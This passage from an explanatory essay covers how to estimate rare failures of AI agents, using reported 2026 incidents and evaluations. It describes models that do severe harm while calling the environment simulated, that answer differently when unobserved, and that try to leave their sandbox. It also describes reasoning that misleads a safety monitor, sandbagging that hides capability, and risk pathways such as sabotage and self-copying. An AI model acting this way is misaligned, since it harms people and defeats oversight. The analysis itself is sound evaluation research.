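The test result is about 17 times too low for the first model and 86 times too low for the second. Sampling from a model altered to fail more often doesn't correct this, because the importance weights recover the original model's behaviour at the test's value of $s$.

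Most worry about test recognition concerns the first row, but Anthropic's replication looks more like the second. In 76% of the runs in which Mythos 5 did severe harm, its written reasoning treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, its reasoning treated the computers as real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. It never did severe harm while stating that both the computers and the people were real.

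This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model can mistake the real world for a test, as these models did. In the second row, about nine-tenths of the failures in use come from the 1% of runs in which the model makes this mistake. Such mistakes might be common. Anthropic suggests that, because many of its training environments are simulations, its models may lean towards concluding that they are in a test whenever they are uncertain.

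If testers could tell which runs the model treated as real, they could correct for the difference by making the model's suspicion of a test one more variable in the scenario. With the numbers above, runs that it treats as real would get a weight of $0.99/0.05=19.8$ and the others a weight of $0.01/0.95$, or about 0.011. The tester would still have to know $s$ in real use and judge the model's belief correctly.

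Anthropic's experience suggests that this second condition is very hard to meet. In July it said that the models had attacked real targets because they believed them to be part of the simulation. By September it had withdrawn that explanation, and said it should not have made such strong claims on the basis of what the models wrote. Several experiments had changed its mind:

- The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points within the PyPI run, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.
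- They showed the outputs of the model's tools, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system than the model had been during the run.
- They asked the model about its actions afterwards. It was more willing to admit possible harm when they told it that no outside observer would see the answers.

The first result suggests that the stated belief was partly an excuse for the behaviour rather than its cause. If so, sorting runs by what the model writes about its surroundings would give the wrong $h_T$ and $h_R$. The third result shows directly that the model's answers vary with whether it expects an observer, although this result covers what the model said afterwards, not what it did.

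The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. In the replication, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer than Mythos 5, did severe harm in 31% and 33% of runs. They concluded less often than Mythos 5 that the scenario was fake (a lower $s$), and did severe harm less often when they reached that conclusion (a lower $h_T$). But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the evaluation. The improvement should largely carry over to real use if training is the reason, but it may not if the models recognised the test.

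A model's written reasoning can also mislead the failure indicator. Anthropic ran its offline monitor, a language model that reads transcripts and flags dangerous behaviour, on the PyPI run. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, but about 50% when the researchers removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left only the actions and their results. The repeated statements that nothing was real had led the monitor to the same conclusion. An estimate that relied on this monitor would have missed much of the harm.

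### Drawing test cases from real use

A tester can sample situations without listing them by drawing runs at random from real use. Each kind of situation, including kinds that nobody has named, then appears on average as often as it does in real use. OpenAI's replay of past conversations and coding sessions uses this approach. Real conversations should also give a model fewer reasons to suspect a test than invented ones do.

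Importance sampling can work with such a log even though nobody has a formula for how likely each entry was. If the log holds $N$ runs, each has a base probability of $1/N$. A tester who picks run $i$ with probability $q_i$ gives it a weight of

$$w_i=\frac{1/N}{q_i}.$$

Suppose a log holds 10 million runs, and a classifier that takes little compute marks 10,000 of them as risky. The tester replays 2,000 runs, half of them from the risky group. Each risky run has a weight of 0.002. If 20 of the 1,000 risky replays fail, they add $20\times0.002/2{,}000$, or two failures per 100,000 runs, to the estimated failure rate. Crude Monte Carlo would need a million replays to find 20 such failures.

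The saving is real only if the classifier misses few failures. Even if the 1,000 replays from the unmarked group contain no failures, by the rule of three the failure rate there could still be as high as three in 1,000, which is 150 times the measured risk. The tester therefore needs a separate reason to trust the classifier. A classifier trained on past failures will tend to miss unfamiliar ones, which are the ones this kind of sampling is supposed to catch.

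The log also comes from people's use of an earlier model. They may give a more capable model longer tasks and more access, and no record of those runs exists yet. A log of customers' conversations would also have missed the 2026 incidents, which happened during a company's own testing, so a developer needs to sample its internal use too. Anthropic says its offline monitoring now covers nearly all internal use of agents, but the PyPI run shows how such monitoring can fail.

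### Automated search for failures

Search does not need the base distribution. As with worst-case search for vehicles, one harmful run proves that the failure exists, whatever its probability. For its replications, Anthropic used an automated auditor, a language model that builds a simulated scenario and adapts it as it goes to try to bring out bad behaviour. The auditor can produce many variations that no person wrote down. The problem also appeared outside cybersecurity. In a second set of scenarios, the models had ordinary software, data and operations tasks that they could not finish without testing or breaking the limits of their *sandbox*, the closed environment that is supposed to contain them.

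| Model | Severe harm in the capture-the-flag scenario | Attempts to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These percentages are not failure rates in use, and Anthropic warns that they are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because the auditor pushes for failures. They also don't establish which model is safer, because Sonnet 5 does better than Mythos 5.1 in the first scenario and worse in the second, and nobody knows how common each kind of situation is. If these were the only two kinds and both failures were equally bad, Mythos 5.1 would be safer as long as the first kind made up less than about 55% of the total.

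A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, though a good control can strengthen it. Anthropic also built a simplified version of an attack in which OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. None of the eight production models attacked the simulated platform, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks attacked it in 38% of runs. The scenario can therefore bring out the attack in a model inclined to make it, which strengthens the evidence from the production models. That evidence still covers only the variants that Anthropic ran, and a model that recognised them as tests could have held back.

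### Design domains for agents

An operator can also shrink the problem by limiting what the agent can do. If an agent has no route to the production database, no combination of credentials, errors and bad decisions will delete it, and the tester doesn't have to list the combinations. Mirto and colleagues put "bounded-autonomy specifications", written limits on what an agent may do by itself, at the centre of their research agenda. Such limits resemble a vehicle's operational design domain and share its main gap. They define which situations may occur but not how often, so the tester still needs an operational profile inside the limits.

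Some limits are easier to enforce for agents than for cars. A robotaxi has to recognise a construction zone to avoid it, but an agent can be run without a network connection. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. But the limit existed only in the instructions, and the models found that the network was open.

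A tester could handle such holes by importance sampling: leave the boundary open in every run, measure how often the agent does harm, and multiply that rate by how often boundaries are open in reality. Someone would have to measure that frequency, and the holes are unlikely to be independent. The same partner built the exercises behind all four incidents, so one mistake can affect many runs.

A car usually leaves its domain because conditions changed or its sensors missed something, whereas an agent with an impossible task may try to break through the boundary. Mythos 5 tried this in 59% of the sandbox runs. A boundary strong enough to prevent accidental crossings may therefore be too weak for an agent, so testing has to include the boundary itself.

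Some products check each action before it takes effect, which doesn't require anyone to foresee the whole situation. Anthropic replayed three of the incidents through the classifier that does this in its coding product. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. The research model's run looked unusually like a legitimate exercise, which the classifier was instructed to allow. Stricter cybersecurity classifiers would have stopped all three runs almost at once, because they react to even a description of such an exercise, which is why Anthropic switches them off for these tests. Tight limits are safest for agents with narrow jobs, but many people want agents for broad ones.

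### How Anthropic argues that the risk is low

AI companies already have to judge the risk of very rare, very serious failures, and they do so without a weighted estimate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers whether a misaligned model with wide access inside an organisation could cause a catastrophe, for example by sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. The company rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

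The argument divides the risk into parts, much as a tester would factor a probability. It separates misalignment known to Anthropic from misalignment the company may have missed, and behaviour that would appear almost everywhere from behaviour limited to particular contexts. Each part has verbal ratings, such as "low" and "somewhat likely", for how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do and whether the company would stop it in time. Test results, monitoring and judgement support these ratings.

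The report's argument relies on assumptions about both problems from this section. The report examines eight pathways to catastrophe and claims that this list is sufficient, mainly because Anthropic has thought hard about what else could happen. It has no counterpart to the Good–Turing estimate, and could hardly have one, since there have been no catastrophes to count. The report also claims that the models are unlikely to be able to evade oversight without leaving evidence. Much of the argument depends on this claim, because it allows Anthropic to treat the absence of observed sabotage as evidence that there is none. The report acknowledges as limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes, and that misalignment confined to certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

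METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' still limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

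The review was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says the company made no redactions and that no conclusions changed.

An argument from limited capability avoids both of this section's problems. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, its failure indicator is 0 in every situation, whether or not testers listed the situation or the model suspects a test. Similarly, a vehicle that can't exceed walking pace won't cause a high-speed crash on any road. But the argument requires testers to have measured the model's full ability, which a model could conceal by underperforming. It also stops holding once models improve enough to carry out such a plan, and Anthropic acknowledges in its report that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. A claim of low risk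 would then have to rest on the model's behaviour and the safeguards around it, where Jurkovic and colleagues found the evidence weaker.
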